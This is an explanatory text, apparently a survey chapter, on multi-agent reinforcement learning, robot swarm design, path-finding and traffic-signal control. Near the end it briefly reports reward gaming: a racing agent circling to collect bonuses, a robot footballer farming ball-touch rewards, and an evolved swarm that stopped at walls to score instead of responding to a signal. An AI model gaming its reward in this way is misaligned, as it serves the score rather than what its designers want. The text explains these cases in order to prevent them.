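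The payoffs stayed the same throughout, but the value of B2 to agent B rose from −5.7 to 6 and then to 7 as A's behaviour changed.

The final pair, A2 and B2, is an equilibrium because neither agent can do better by changing its action alone. Claus and Boutilier proved that independent learners almost surely reach an equilibrium in such games if their exploration fades in a suitable way, but that equilibrium may not be the best one. In another of their games, the team earns 10 if both agents choose their first action or both choose their third, 2 if both choose their second, and a penalty if one chooses the first and the other the third. With a penalty of −100, the agents are virtually certain to end up choosing the pair that earns 2.

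Claus and Boutilier found that seeing each other's actions made agents only slightly faster at coordinating in a simple game. These agents kept a value for every pair of actions and a record of how often the partner had chosen each one. They learned that a better pair existed, but they still judged each action by its average result against the partner's past behaviour. More optimistic agents, which gave equal weight to that average and to the best result an action could bring if the partner matched it, reached the best equilibrium even with a penalty of −10.

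### Who earned the reward?

A shared reward also makes it hard to tell how much each agent contributed, a problem called credit assignment. Panait and Luke give the example of robots that collect rock samples. If every robot is rewarded for the team's total, one that wandered uselessly gets the same reward as one that found ten rocks. Rewarding each robot only for its own rocks would give nothing to a robot that helped by scouting.

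A single learner that controls the whole team avoids the moving target that agents create for one another when they learn separately, and it doesn't have to divide the reward between them. But the number of joint actions grows exponentially with the number of agents, so ten agents with five actions each have 5¹⁰, or nearly 10 million, joint actions. The learner also needs every agent's observations at every step, which the agents may be unable to send.

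Researchers have looked for something in between since at least 1993, when Tan's *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* compared independent learners with agents that shared their sensations, experiences or learned policies. The most common approach today is centralised training for decentralised execution. *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution* (Amato, 2024) uses the term for any method that trains agents with information they will lack when they act. For instance, a simulator can provide the full state of the environment during training, as long as each finished policy needs only its own agent's history.

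### Value decomposition

One family of methods learns a value for the team's joint action but builds it out of separate values for the agents. The simplest version is the value decomposition network, or VDN. It assumes that the joint value is roughly a sum:

$$Q(\mathbf{h},\mathbf{a}) \approx \sum_i Q_i(h_i,a_i)$$

Here hᵢ is agent i's own history of actions and observations, and aᵢ its next action. A neural network replaces the table of values, since there are far too many histories to list. Amato sets out the training roughly as follows:

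1. Each agent usually takes the action with its own highest value and sometimes a random one. The program stores the episode.
2. The program draws a stored episode and, for each step, adds up the values that the agents' networks give to the actions they took.
3. It calculates a target y, which is the team's reward plus the discounted sum of each agent's best value at the next step.
4. It adjusts all the networks to reduce the squared difference between the sum and the target.

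In symbols, step 3 is

$$y = r + \gamma \sum_i \max_{a_i'} Q_i^{-}(h_i',a_i')$$

where the minus sign marks an older copy of each network, which keeps the target steady for a while. Suppose two agents give their actions values of 3 and 4, the team earns 2, the best next values are 5 and 5, and γ is 0.9. The target is 2 + 0.9 × 10 = 11, while the sum is only 7, so training raises both values. A useless action may get some credit this way in one episode. Over many episodes, though, each network can pick up only the part of the team's reward that varies with what its own agent saw and did.

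After training, each agent uses its own network to choose the action with the highest value. Ten agents with five actions each then compare 50 values instead of one for each of about 10 million joint actions. This works only if the agents' individually best actions together form the best joint action, a condition known as Individual-Global-Max.

The climbing game violates VDN's assumption. If both agents choose at random and we fit a sum to the nine payoffs by least squares, A3 with B3 gets the highest fitted value, about 8.8. A1 with B1, which is actually worth 11, gets about −9.2, so the agents can still settle on the worse pair despite central training.

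QMIX, a widely used successor, replaces the sum with a small mixing network that can use the full state during training. The network's weights cannot be negative, so raising one agent's value never lowers the team's. This covers many more cases than a sum does, but QMIX still ranks each agent's actions in a fixed order. It therefore cannot represent the climbing game, where A1 is better than A3 if B chooses B1 and much worse if B chooses B2. Amato notes that QMIX should fail in general when an agent's best choice depends on what teammates do at the same step.

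Later methods loosen the restriction. Weighted QMIX accepts less accurate value estimates for poor joint actions in order to estimate the best one accurately. QPLEX separates the value of an agent's best action from the loss caused by choosing another, and it can in principle represent every value function that meets the Individual-Global-Max condition. *Learning Who Talks to Whom* (2026) extends value decomposition beyond games and robots, using it to schedule which members of a team of language models communicate.

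### A shared critic

The other main family of methods trains two kinds of network. An actor is an agent's policy, which gives a probability for each action. A critic estimates the team's expected return from the current situation. Agents need only the actor after training, so the critic can use any information the simulator has.

Yu, Velu and colleagues (2021), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of PPO in Cooperative Multi-Agent Games*, studied a version of this called MAPPO, or multi-agent PPO. It extends the algorithm that Zhang and colleagues used as a comparison for their robots. In Hanabi, for example, MAPPO's critic receives the player's own hidden cards. Training repeats these steps:

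1. The agents play a batch of episodes with their current policies.
2. For each action, the algorithm calculates an advantage Â, which is roughly how much better the return was than the critic predicted.
3. It makes actions with a positive advantage more likely and actions with a negative advantage less likely.
4. It adjusts the critic so that its predictions come closer to the actual returns. The agents then play a new batch.

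The critic takes luck out of the learning signal. If it predicts a score of 20 from a Hanabi deal and the team scores 18, the advantage is −2, even if 18 is above the team's usual score.

Step 3 maximises the average of

$$\min\bigl(\rho \hat{A},\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho, 1-\varepsilon, 1+\varepsilon)\,\hat{A}\bigr), \qquad \rho = \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a \mid o)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a \mid o)}$$

plus a small bonus for keeping the policy random enough to explore. Here o is what the agent observes, and ρ is the ratio of an action's new probability to its old one. The clip function cuts the ratio off at 1 − ε and 1 + ε. If ε is 0.2 and a good action had a probability of 0.10, the objective gives no further credit for raising it above 0.12 in this round. Yu and colleagues think such limits matter especially in teams, because each agent's change shifts the target for its teammates. In line with this,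 reusing a batch 15 times led to worse policies on difficult tasks than reusing it 5 or 10 times.

MAPPO doesn't fully solve credit assignment, since the advantage still measures the whole team's result. The COMA algorithm credits each agent with the difference between the team's result and the average result over that agent's possible actions, with the other agents' actions held fixed. In a round of the climbing game where A plays A3 and B plays B1, both earn 0. A's three actions average −6.3 when B plays B1, so A gets a credit of +6.3. B's three actions average 3.7 when A plays A3, so B gets −3.7. According to *Revisiting Action Factorization for Complex Action Spaces* (2026), these extra comparisons increase the computation COMA needs.

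*Structured Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) says that central value functions help with the moving-target problem, credit assignment and the choice between equilibria, but become hard to learn as the number of joint actions grows.

### Learning from recorded play

Agents can also learn from recordings of a team that already cooperates. Panait and Luke found this rare in 2005, because often nobody can supply the correct actions for a complex team problem. Where good recordings exist, behaviour cloning is a simple way to learn from them. For every recorded moment, it adjusts the policy to make the player's action more probable given what the player observed.

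However, the recordings show only the situations that the original players got into. When a cloned agent makes a small mistake, it lands in a slightly unusual situation where it has few examples to follow. This makes another mistake more likely, which takes the agent further from the recorded situations. Recordings of skilled players contain few examples of recovery because these players rarely get into trouble.

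A cloned chef's total number of bad moves can depend heavily on whether it recovers from its mistakes. As a rough calculation, suppose it has a 1% chance of making a mistake at each step of a 400-step Overcooked game. If it always recovers at once, it makes about 4 bad moves on average. If its first mistake instead puts it in unfamiliar situations where every later move is bad, it makes about 303. Real agents, such as Carroll and colleagues' cloned chefs, which sometimes got stuck, fall somewhere between these extremes.

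The drift is worse in teams because any member's mistake can put everyone in an unfamiliar situation. If two cloned chefs each err in 1% of steps, at least one of them errs in about 2%. The recorded players also adjusted to each other, and a cloned partner may not respond as the original did.

One remedy is to let the cloned agent play, ask an expert what it should have done in the situations it reached, and add the answers to the training data. Another is to continue with reinforcement learning, so that the agent practises recovering from its own mistakes. TiKick, a system for simulated football, starts from expert recordings and then learns by trial and error. Yu and colleagues compared its published results with those of MAPPO, which learned without recordings. MAPPO scored more often in three of the four scenarios with figures for both, including corner kicks (66% of attempts against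 33%). TiKick did slightly better in the fourth (79% against 77%). The systems were trained differently, so this isn't a clean test of whether recordings help, but it does show that a team can learn without them when it has a simulator and a reward.

### What the methods achieve and what they cost

Yu and colleagues also tested MAPPO in StarCraft, a war game in which each agent controls one unit. After at most 10 million training steps per map, MAPPO had a median win rate above 90% on 20 of 23 maps. An independent version, whose critic received only the agent's own observations, did about as well on most maps. Giving the critic central information helped more in the largest battle, with 27 units against 30, where MAPPO won 94% of games and the independent version won 70%.

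The results in Hanabi are similar, though training took up to 10 billion steps. With two players, the independent version averaged 24.0 points out of 25 and MAPPO 23.9. With five players, MAPPO averaged 23.0, compared with 21.3 for VDN and 20.8 for the independent version. So the agents can learn to read hints without a built-in model of what their teammates intend. All these scores come from self-play.

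Researchers have since looked for tasks that are harder to learn. *Multi-Agent Craftax* (Al Omari, Matthews and colleagues, 2025) adapts a survival game in which players gather resources, make tools and fight their way down through nine levels. A successful game takes tens of thousands of steps. After a billion steps of practice, MAPPO earned less than 15% of the maximum reward, whatever the size of the team. When all agents shared the reward, results fell as the team grew. They fell less when each agent received its own reward, which suggests that credit assignment was part of the problem. Competition for food and materials probably contributed too.

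In a second version of the game, three agents have different abilities and must trade. Only the Forager can collect food and water, only the Miner can dig for stone and ore, and only the Warrior can make good swords. MAPPO's agents learned some of this trading, with the Miner passing stone to the Warrior, which made swords from it. This happened less often with independent learners and not at all with a method based on value decomposition. But MAPPO earned the lowest total reward of the three methods, so more cooperation of this kind didn't make the team better overall.

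Most of the agents died of hunger or thirst. Gathering water affects an agent's health only many steps later, and the algorithms had difficulty linking the two. Another 4 billion training steps added only 2% of the maximum reward, and fewer than 2% of games reached the third level. These results are for agents that start from nothing in teams of three or four, and they don't rule out that other methods would do much better.

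With a fast simulator, agents can now collect many samples quickly. Al Omari and colleagues ran 250 million steps of their game with independent learners in under an hour on a single graphics processor. At that rate, a billion steps take less than four hours. A physical robot making ten decisions a second would need more than three years to take as many. Learning on this scale is therefore usually impractical without a fast simulator.

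Better information during training can reduce the number of samples agents need. In a coordination game in *Centralized Critics for N-Agent Ad Hoc Teamwork* (2026), agents came close to the best policy much sooner when the critic received the whole team's histories than when it received only those of the agents the algorithm controlled. Domain knowledge can also reduce this number, as the simplified physics models did for Zhang and colleagues' robots.

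### What people still decide

Nobody told these agents how to cooperate, but people made many decisions that shaped what the agents could learn, most obviously the choice of reward. When Al Omari and colleagues saw their agents dying of thirst, they added a reward of 0.1 for each unit of food or water gained and a penalty of 0.1 for each unit lost, and results improved noticeably. Adding rewards for useful intermediate steps is called reward shaping, and here it required somebody to watch the games and understand why the agents were failing.

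Choosing the inputs also takes expert judgement. Yu and colleagues tried several inputs for the critic in StarCraft. Combining all the agents' observations gave poor results, particularly with many agents. The game's summary of the battle worked better but omitted details such as which actions an agent could take. The best inputs combined the summary with the agent's own observations. One version also removed the overlap between them, which required a person to know which features were duplicated. In the survival game, designers gave each agent its teammates' health, role and current requests, so the agents never had to work these out.

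The simulator contains the most domain knowledge, which is easy to overlook because the simulator isn't part of the learning algorithm. In the survival game, it sets the roles and includes ready-made actions for requesting a resource and handing one over, so the agents only had to learn when to use them. Agents also need teammates to practise with in the simulator. In the experiments above, these were other agents learning at the same time. Preparing an agent for partners it has never met takes a different kind of training.

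## When does learning beat expert design?

Researchers seldom give an expert and a learning algorithm the same robots, the same task and a similar amount of time. *AutoMoDe-Chocolate* (Francesca, Brambilla and colleagues, 2015) did this with a robot swarm, a large group of simple robots that share one program and have no leader. Swarms are hard to program by hand because a goal such as gathering in one place applies to the whole group, but the program has to tell each robot what to do. Nobody has a general method for deriving the program from the goal, so people usually write a program, watch it in a simulator and revise it until the swarm does what they want.

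### Five tasks and four design methods

The robots were e-pucks, which have two wheels and are 7 cm across. Each could sense obstacles, light, the colour of the floor (black, grey or white) and the distance and direction of other robots within 70 cm. They exchanged no messages. Five doctoral students with about two years' experience in swarm robotics each set one task for 20 robots in a walled arena of about 5 square metres:

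- gather in a shelter, a white area with walls on three sides;
- form a connected network that covers as much ground as possible;
- spread over the arena while keeping off three black circles;
- fill a white square and surround a black circle;
- gather on a black circle, using a lamp and a white circle as landmarks.

The robots had two minutes for each task, and a ceiling camera recorded their positions for the score. The students did not know which design methods would compete. *An Experiment in Automatic Design of Robot Swarms* (Francesca, Brambilla and colleagues, 2014), an earlier account of the first half of the work, adds that they knew one method put together ready-made modules, but not what the modules did.

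Four methods then produced a program for each task.

1. EvoStick evolves a small neural network that turns 24 inputs, mostly sensor readings, directly into two wheel speeds. The network has 50 adjustable numbers. The algorithm starts with 100 random networks and tries each in 10 simulated runs. It keeps the best 20, makes 80 copies of them with random changes, and repeats the process. This is learning by trial and error, though the algorithm sees only the score of each whole run.
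2. Vanilla combines 12 modules that experts wrote beforehand. Six are behaviours: explore, stop, approach light, avoid light, approach other robots, avoid other robots. The other six are conditions for switching between behaviours, such as black floor or many neighbours. Vanilla draws random combinations of up to four behaviours, tests them in simulation and drops those that do significantly worse than others.
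3. Unconstrained designers write any program they like and may reuse their own old code.
4. Constrained designers combine Vanilla's 12 modules by hand.

In one simple combination of modules, a robot approaches other robots until it reaches black floor, then stops. While stopped, it has a one in four chance of setting off again every tenth of a second, and it also sets off if the floor is grey.

The students who had set the tasks were also the designers. Each worked on two tasks set by colleagues, one without constraints and one with the modules, and had four hours for each. For each task, the algorithms had 200,000 simulated runs, which took about 2 hours and 20 minutes on 400 processor cores. The students had a slight advantage in elapsed time, but the algorithms used more than 900 hours of processor time and simulated about 278 days of swarm activity, far more than a person could watch.

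Nobody could adjust the algorithms to a particular task or try a program on the real robots before the final test. *Recent trends in robot learning and evolution for swarm robotics* explains why the ban on adjustment matters. If a person may look at the result, change the settings and rerun the process, the program's quality again depends on that person's skill.

### What happened on the real robots

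In Study A, each of the 20 programs ran 10 times on the robots. Across all five tasks, the constrained designers ranked first and Vanilla second, and the differences were statistically significant.

| | A person designs the program | An algorithm designs the program |
|---|---|---|
| **Without the modules** | Unconstrained designers: significantly worse than Vanilla | EvoStick: significantly worse than Vanilla |
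| **With the 12 modules** | Constrained designers: first | Vanilla: second |

Having the modules therefore mattered more than whether a person or an algorithm did the designing. There were exceptions on single tasks. EvoStick was among the best two methods at forming a network, and all four methods came within a few centimetres of one another at spreading over the arena. EvoStick did worst at the task of filling the square and surrounding the circle, where four runs left either the square or the circle without any robots.

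The constrained designers had beaten Vanilla using the same modules, so Francesca and colleagues concluded that the problem was Vanilla's search algorithm. They replaced it, keeping the modules and the number of simulated runs the same, and called the new method Chocolate. Vanilla draws all its candidates at the start, while Chocolate works in rounds, drawing new candidates that resemble the survivors of the previous round.

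Study B compared Chocolate with Vanilla and the constrained designers in another 150 runs, for a total of 350. It also reran the older programs because the robots had worn in the meantime. Chocolate ranked significantly above both Vanilla and the constrained designers. It clearly beat the designers at the two gathering tasks, did about as well at forming a network and spreading out, and had a better median at the square and the circle.

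This was the first controlled experiment in which an automatic method outperformed human designers of robot swarms, but it was small. Each method produced one program per task, so the ten runs measure how reliably that program works, not how much another designer's program would have differed. All five designers came from one research group. In their supplementary material, Francesca, Brambilla and colleagues (2014) defend the choice of doctoral students by noting that students had programmed the robots in 72 of the 78 articles on swarm robotics from their laboratory over five years. The students are therefore typical of the people who do this work, though perhaps not of the best who could do it. Engineers outside an experiment would also test their programs on real robots and correct them.

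### Bias, variance and the gap between simulation and reality

Simulators never match the world exactly, so programs often do worse on real robots than in simulation. Roboticists call this the reality gap. EvoStick lost the most performance in Study A, but the unconstrained designers' programs also lost some. The programs made from modules mostly lost less, except for Vanilla's in the network task.

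Francesca and colleagues explain this with an idea from statistics. Suppose someone fits a model to a random sample of data in order to predict a value f. The expected squared error of the prediction f̂ has two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat f-f)^2\big]=\underbrace{\big(\mathbb{E}[\hat f]-f\big)^2}_{\text{bias}^2}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat f-\mathbb{E}[\hat f])^2\big]}_{\text{variance}}$$

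Bias is the difference between a model's average prediction over many samples and the true value, and variance measures how much the prediction changes from sample to sample. Suppose the true value is 10. A flexible model that predicts 4 from one sample and 16 from another is right on average, so its bias is 0, but its variance is 36. A rigid model that predicts 8 and 10 is slightly wrong on average, with a squared bias of 1 and a variance of 1, but its expected squared error is only 2, compared with 36 for the flexible model.

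A neural network corresponds to the flexible model. It can represent many behaviours, including some that work only because of a quirk in the simulator. Restricting programs to twelve modules and at most four behaviours leaves far less room for this. The restriction introduces bias by ruling out some good programs, but those that remain are more likely to work on real robots.

This is more an analogy than a derivation, because the formula concerns random samples, whereas every method in the study used the same imperfect simulator. Part of the humans' results may also have a simpler explanation, since the modules came with working obstacle avoidance, which saved the constrained designers some of their four hours. But lack of time alone would not explain why the unconstrained designers' programs scored well in simulation and then performed worse on the robots. The students had expected to do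 better without constraints.

The modules that Chocolate combines contain expert knowledge, because somebody decided that approaching light and counting neighbours would be useful to an e-puck and wrote the code for it. Chocolate's success therefore shows that an algorithm can replace the person who fits existing modules to a new task, but not that learning can do without experts. EvoStick, the method in the study that came closest to doing without them, performed worse than Chocolate.

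### Later swarm experiments

More advanced learning algorithms did not close the gap. *Empirical assessment and comparison of neuro-evolutionary methods for the automatic off-line design* (Hasselmann, Ligot and colleagues, 2021) tested nine versions of four ways to evolve neural networks, including EvoStick, on five tasks with 20 e-pucks. Each method produced ten programs per task. In simulation, the networks did about as well as Chocolate, and sometimes better. On the real robots, they were barely better than a random walk, in which each robot drives straight ahead and turns when it meets an obstacle. Chocolate's performance dropped much less between simulation and the real robots, where it beat all of them.

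The random walk scored about the same in simulation and in reality, which suggests that the simulator was reasonably accurate. But Hasselmann and colleagues found that simulated robots slide along walls and past one another, while real ones get stuck. Real robots also differ slightly in their sensors and motors, which broke up the orderly circling that some networks relied on. Correcting these now known faults might help the next programs, but a different task could depend on faults that nobody has noticed.

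A change of robot has a similar effect. In *Automatic off-line design of robot swarms*, Kegeleirs, Garzón Ramos and colleagues (2023) ran programs designed for three e-pucks on three Mercators, which are about three times as large but have equivalent sensors, and ran programs designed for the Mercators on the e-pucks. In simulation, EvoStick's networks outperformed Chocolate's programs on the robots they had evolved for, but did worse than Chocolate's after the swap. Running the design method again for the new robot worked better than transferring a program. For a learned program, this takes mostly computer time, whereas a person designing by hand would have to start revising again.

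Two other comparisons involved more varied designers and harder coordination. In *Automatic design of stigmergy-based behaviours for robot swarms*, Salman, Garzón Ramos and Birattari (2024) gave eight e-puck robots a lamp that leaves a fading magenta trail on a specially coated floor, much as ants leave scent. Ten people, from bachelor students to postdoctoral researchers, combined ready-made modules by hand for four missions, and an algorithm called Habanero combined the same modules.

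In one mission the robots had to gather without being able to sense one another. Human designers mostly had them lay trails constantly. In simulation this worked as well as Habanero's programs, but the real robots got caught in their own trails and ended up in separate groups. Habanero's robots marked the floor only occasionally, so a few spots stood out as meeting points. Over all four missions, Habanero did significantly better than the human designers, who in turn did better than an evolved network. This evidence is stronger than the 2015 study's because each method produced ten programs per mission. Habanero and the human designers did not differ significantly in the mission where robots had to stop at a signal and pass it on.

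Garzón Ramos and Birattari (2024), in *Automatically designing robot swarms in environments populated by other robots*, studied robots that had to work with others whose rules they did not know. Five "shepherds" had to group, scatter or herd ten "sheep", which approached shepherds showing magenta, fled from those showing cyan, or did both, depending on the version. Neither the algorithms nor the three human designers were told these rules, and they could discover them only by running simulations. An algorithm that combined modules and one that evolved networks both beat the human designers over nine scenarios. The human designers seldom used the colours and mostly had the shepherds push the sheep by moving close to them.

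Garzón Ramos and Birattari tested this only in simulation, which may be why the evolved networks did about as well as the modules. The result fits Sugawara and Lesser's argument for learning, that nobody can anticipate every situation. But the algorithms had 100,000 runs with the same sheep they would later face, so they never had to handle unfamiliar ones.

One laboratory in Brussels, which also develops the module-based methods, led all of these experiments. Other groups might choose different tasks or better-prepared human designers.

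### Path-finding: where the planner still leads

In warehouses, hundreds of robots may have to reach their destinations without colliding. Researchers study a simplified version of this problem called multi-agent path-finding. Robots stand on a grid, and at each step every robot moves to an adjacent cell or waits. Two robots may not occupy the same cell or swap places. Researchers often measure a plan by the sum of the robots' travel times.

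Here the strongest hand-designed competitor is a planner that searches for paths, and many of the best planners use a rule called PIBT. Each robot ranks the cells it could move to by their distance from its goal, and robots choose in order of priority. If a robot chooses an occupied cell, the robot standing there inherits its priority and must find another cell. If it can't, the first robot tries its next choice. The rule takes very little computing, but it looks only one step ahead, and robots can end up blocking each other.

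The planner LaCAM adds a search on top of PIBT. It treats the positions of all the robots as one point in the search and uses PIBT to propose the next. When a proposal doesn't lead to a solution, LaCAM goes back and forces some robots into other cells. It always finds a solution if one exists and otherwise reports that there is none. Its later version, lacam3, also keeps improving the plan until time runs out.

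A learned path-finder is usually a policy that sees only part of the grid. In the basic version of the test platform POGEMA (Skrynnik, Andreychuk and colleagues, 2024), each agent receives the positions of nearby obstacles and agents and the direction of its goal. It earns a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and 0 otherwise. The policy has to work on new maps, with more agents than in training. Skrynnik and colleagues observe that most of the best learned path-finders therefore also use conventional search.

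Learned policies for multi-agent pathfinding were still well behind hand-designed planners in 2025. *Graph Attention-Guided Search for Dense Multi-Agent Pathfinding* (Jain, Okumura and colleagues, 2025) reports that planners such as lacam3 consistently beat them, even at handling large numbers of robots, where policies that act on local information should be strong. The paper also cites a benchmark from the same year in which learned methods had no clear advantage over simple rules. The comparison with lacam3 isn't quite even, since lacam3 knows the whole map and controls every robot. But a warehouse can usually provide a full map and central control, and when it can, there is little reason to do without them.

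Jain and colleagues did find learning useful on crowded maps. Their system, LaGAT, keeps LaCAM's search but uses a neural network to rank the cells for each robot. Ranking by distance ignores the other robots, but the network receives information from nearby robots and can learn, for example, when a detour avoids a jam. LaGAT found better plans for these maps than lacam3 in the time available, even though running the network takes extra computation.

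The network learned by imitating lacam3 on 21,000 practice problems, each with 16 to 32 robots on a small map. MAPF-GPT, a leading learned policy, had used 3.75 million. Training the network took about 100 hours on one graphics processor. Adapting it to one map took another four to eight hours and 1,000 more problems with up to 80 robots. This extra training is reasonable for a warehouse that seldom changes its layout, but less so for a robot team that enters a new building every day.

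LaGAT still depends on hand-written methods at every stage. A planner supplied the training examples, and PIBT keeps plans free of collisions, which the network could not guarantee on its own. When a robot gets stuck, the search goes back to ranking that robot's moves by distance.

In the continuous version of the problem, robots receive a new goal whenever they reach one. The winner of the first competition for this version combined PIBT with repeated re-planning for part of the team. *Lifelong LaCAM with Local Guidance for Lifelong MAPF* (2026) compares leading methods for this version but includes no learned ones. The omission doesn't show that learned methods would have lost, but it means that results from planning papers cannot establish how far behind learning is. Jain and colleagues point to recent progress with a partly learned planner on this version too.

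### Traffic signals and the max-pressure rule

Traffic signals also have to cooperate, because a green light at one junction sends cars to the next. A simple rule called max pressure handles this without any messages about plans. Let q_ij be the number of cars waiting on road i to enter road j, s_ij the rate at which they can cross, and r_jk the share of cars on road j that will go on to road k. The pressure of a signal phase φ, which is a set of movements with a green light, is

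$$P(\varphi)=\sum_{(i,j)\in\varphi}s_{ij}\Big(q_{ij}-\sum_k r_{jk}\,q_{jk}\Big)$$

The junction gives a green light to the phase with the highest pressure. Suppose 12 cars are waiting to go north and 9 are queuing on the road ahead of them, while 8 are waiting to go east and 1 is queuing ahead of them. If the crossing rates are equal, the northbound pressure is 3 times that rate (12 − 9) and the eastbound pressure is 7 times (8 − 1). The eastbound cars go first, although fewer of them are waiting, because the northbound cars would join a longer queue.

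Varaiya (2013), in *Max Pressure Control of a Network of Signalized Intersections*, proved that max pressure control keeps queues from growing without limit whenever any way of setting the signals could do so. The rule needs no forecast of demand. However, the proof assumes that roads have room for queues of any length, and it does not show that the rule minimizes journey times. Reinforcement learning could therefore improve on the rule, because it can be trained directly on waiting or travel times in a simulator.

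The learned controllers that did best often used ideas from the max pressure rule. *PressLight* (Wei and colleagues, 2019) trained signals with pressure as the penalty and obtained shorter average journeys than max pressure in simulation. *Expression Might Be Enough* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) then improved the rule by also counting cars that were still approaching the junction. The improved rule beat earlier methods, including learned ones, but learned controllers that were given the same information outperformed it.

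Part of the apparent advantage of learning, or of rules, can come from the choice of what to measure at a junction, so a comparison should give both methods the same measurements. The written rule still has the advantage where a city has no accurate simulator or can't tolerate bad decisions while a controller learns. It also works at a new junction from the first day.

### Is the problem easier for a learner?

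Bernstein and colleagues (2002), in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*, proved that finding the best joint policy for a Dec-POMDP with a limited number of steps is NEXP-complete, even for two agents. This is worse than the NP-completeness of finding useful social laws, because it has been proved that no algorithm can solve a NEXP-complete problem in polynomial time.

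Counting the policies gives an idea of the difficulty. An agent's policy needs an action for every history of observations. With |O| possible observations, |A| actions and T steps, the number of deterministic policies for one agent is

$$|A|^{\,1+|O|+|O|^2+\dots+|O|^{T-1}}$$

With two actions, two observations and five steps, an agent has 31 possible histories and 2³¹ policies, or about 2 billion. Two agents have 2⁶² pairs of policies, and one more step raises this to 2¹²⁶, a 38-digit number. Accepting a slightly worse policy does not remove the difficulty in general. Rabinovich, Goldman and Rosenschein (2003) showed that even getting within a fixed margin of the best result is NEXP-hard.

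The proof assumes a complete description of the problem and applies to finding the best policy, whether people write it or train it. Lacking that description doesn't make the task easier. The proof therefore gives no reason to prefer learning.

Making the problem smaller helps in practice, and both learned and hand-designed approaches do this. Shoham and Tennenholtz confined their robots to one-way streets, and Chocolate considers at most four behaviours. Path-planners avoid the decentralised problem by giving one program full information and control. The worst case is also a poor guide to ordinary cases, many of which have a structure that makes good solutions easy to find.

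### The bitter lesson and its limits

In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), the reinforcement learning researcher Richard Sutton argues from the history of AI that methods with built-in human knowledge help at first but fall behind general methods that can use more computing power. Computers beat the world chess champion through massive search, which disappointed researchers who had tried to capture how people understand the game. Sutton sees the same pattern in Go, speech recognition and computer vision. He concludes that as computing gets cheaper, researchers would do better to work on methods that scale than to encode expertise.

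Some of the evidence from multi-agent systems is consistent with this. Chocolate overtook the human designers after only its search algorithm was changed, and it could examine far more combinations than they could. MAPPO's success in Hanabi also came from extensive training rather than written conventions.

Path-planners outperform learned policies, which is consistent with Sutton's claim that search and learning are the two methods that scale. It contradicts only the common simplification that learning always wins in the end. However, LaCAM owes much of its speed to PIBT, a rule designed by hand for this problem. LaGAT shows that learning can improve the search without replacing that rule, and some successful robot football systems also combine hand-written and learned parts.

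A more serious limit is that more computing power may not help when the simulator is inaccurate. A chess or Go program can train on as many real games as computing power allows, because a simulated game follows the same rules as a real one. A swarm's simulator only approximates the world, so more search can adapt a program to the simulator's faults. Hasselmann and colleagues found no benefit on real robots from more powerful algorithms. Sutton could reply that better simulators, or far more experience with real robots, would change this, and that may well be true. But anyone who has to deploy a swarm now must use the simulator they have, and for them the benefits of the modules outweigh the bias they introduce.

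### Conditions that favour learning

Taken together, the comparisons suggest that learning is most likely to beat expert design under five conditions.

1. **The objective is measurable.** An algorithm improves the score it receives, whether or not the score captures what people want. In the mission of Salman and colleagues where robots had to keep moving until a signal appeared and then stand still, the evolved network never learned to respond to the signal. Its robots drifted towards the walls and stopped there at about the time when the signal usually came. This sometimes scored well. A human designer who watches the robots would notice the problem, and can also work from an aim that is hard to put into a formula.

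2. **A faithful simulator or ample data is available.** Path-finding on a grid meets this condition completely in the simplified problem, since the rules of movement are exact. Swarms meet it only in part. Ready-made modules can make up for some of a simulator's faults, but they bring back the need for an expert. Recorded examples help if somebody can produce them cheaply, as lacam3 did for LaGAT, which solved most of its practice problems within a second.

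3. **The robots interact in too many ways to enumerate.** Learning had its clearest successes with fading trails, sheep whose rules were hidden, and crowded maps. In each case, the effect of one robot's move depended on what many others had done. At spreading over an arena, by contrast, all methods did about equally well. Where a short rule already comes close to the best result, there is little left to learn.

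4. **One designer controls the whole team.** Every robot in the 2015 study ran the same program, and the planner in a warehouse can move all the robots. The shepherds could not control the sheep, but the algorithms could practise with them as often as needed. None of these results tells us how a learned policy would do with robots from another manufacturer, or with people, for whom learned and rule-based partners need a separate comparison.

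5. **Failures during training are tolerable.** A swarm can fail 200,000 times in a simulator at no cost beyond computing. Signals that learned by trial and error on real streets would cause real traffic jams, and a robot that explores at random may break something. If even rare failures after training are unacceptable, a written safeguard such as PIBT has to remain in place, and a rule with a proof may be preferable even if its average result is slightly worse.

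## How can partial expert knowledge be built into learning?

Most designers know something useful about a task even if they can't write the whole policy. A football coach may know that teammates should spread out without knowing where each of them should run. The ready-made modules in Chocolate are one way to give a learner such knowledge. Designers can also put it into the reward, into the way they divide a task into skills, or into a written objective that coordinates separately learned skills. Any of this knowledge may be wrong, and how much that hurts performance depends on whether the learner can recover.

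### A bonus that agents can't farm

With reward shaping, an agent may collect the bonuses for progress instead of finishing the task. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions* describes a racing-game agent that went around in circles. Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) give the example of a robot footballer with a bonus for getting the ball. If it touches the ball repeatedly, the bonuses can add up to more than the reward for a goal.

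Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, identified a form of bonus that avoids this problem. The designer gives every state s a potential Φ(s), a number that expresses how promising the state looks. When the agent moves from s to s′, it receives an extra reward of

$$F = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

where γ is the discount factor that the agent already uses. The agent gains by moving to a more promising state and pays when it moves back.

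Suppose a robot footballer needs one step to win the ball and one more to either score or lose it. A goal is worth 10 and ends the game, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. With a plain bonus of 5 for winning the ball, a robot that wins it and scores earns 5 + 0.9 × 10 = 14. A robot that wins and loses the ball forever earns 5 + 0.81 × 5 + 0.81² × 5 + …, or about 26.3, so the best policy is never to score.

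Now let the potential be 5 when the robot has the ball and 0 otherwise, including after a goal. Winning the ball brings 0.9 × 5 − 0 = 4.5. Losing it brings 0.9 × 0 − 5 = −5, which counts as −4.5 because it comes one step later, so the loop earns nothing.

| Extra reward | Win the ball, then score | Win and lose the ball forever |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9 | 0 |
| Plain bonus of 5 | 14 | 26.3 |
| Potential-based | 9 | 0 |

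The same cancellation happens on any path, as *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) sets out. Each intermediate potential is added once and subtracted once, so after T steps only γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀) is left. If the final state has a potential of 0, every policy's return from a given starting state changes by the same amount, so the best policy stays the best. Ng and colleagues also showed that any other kind of extra reward can make a worse policy look best, unless the designer knows more about the task.

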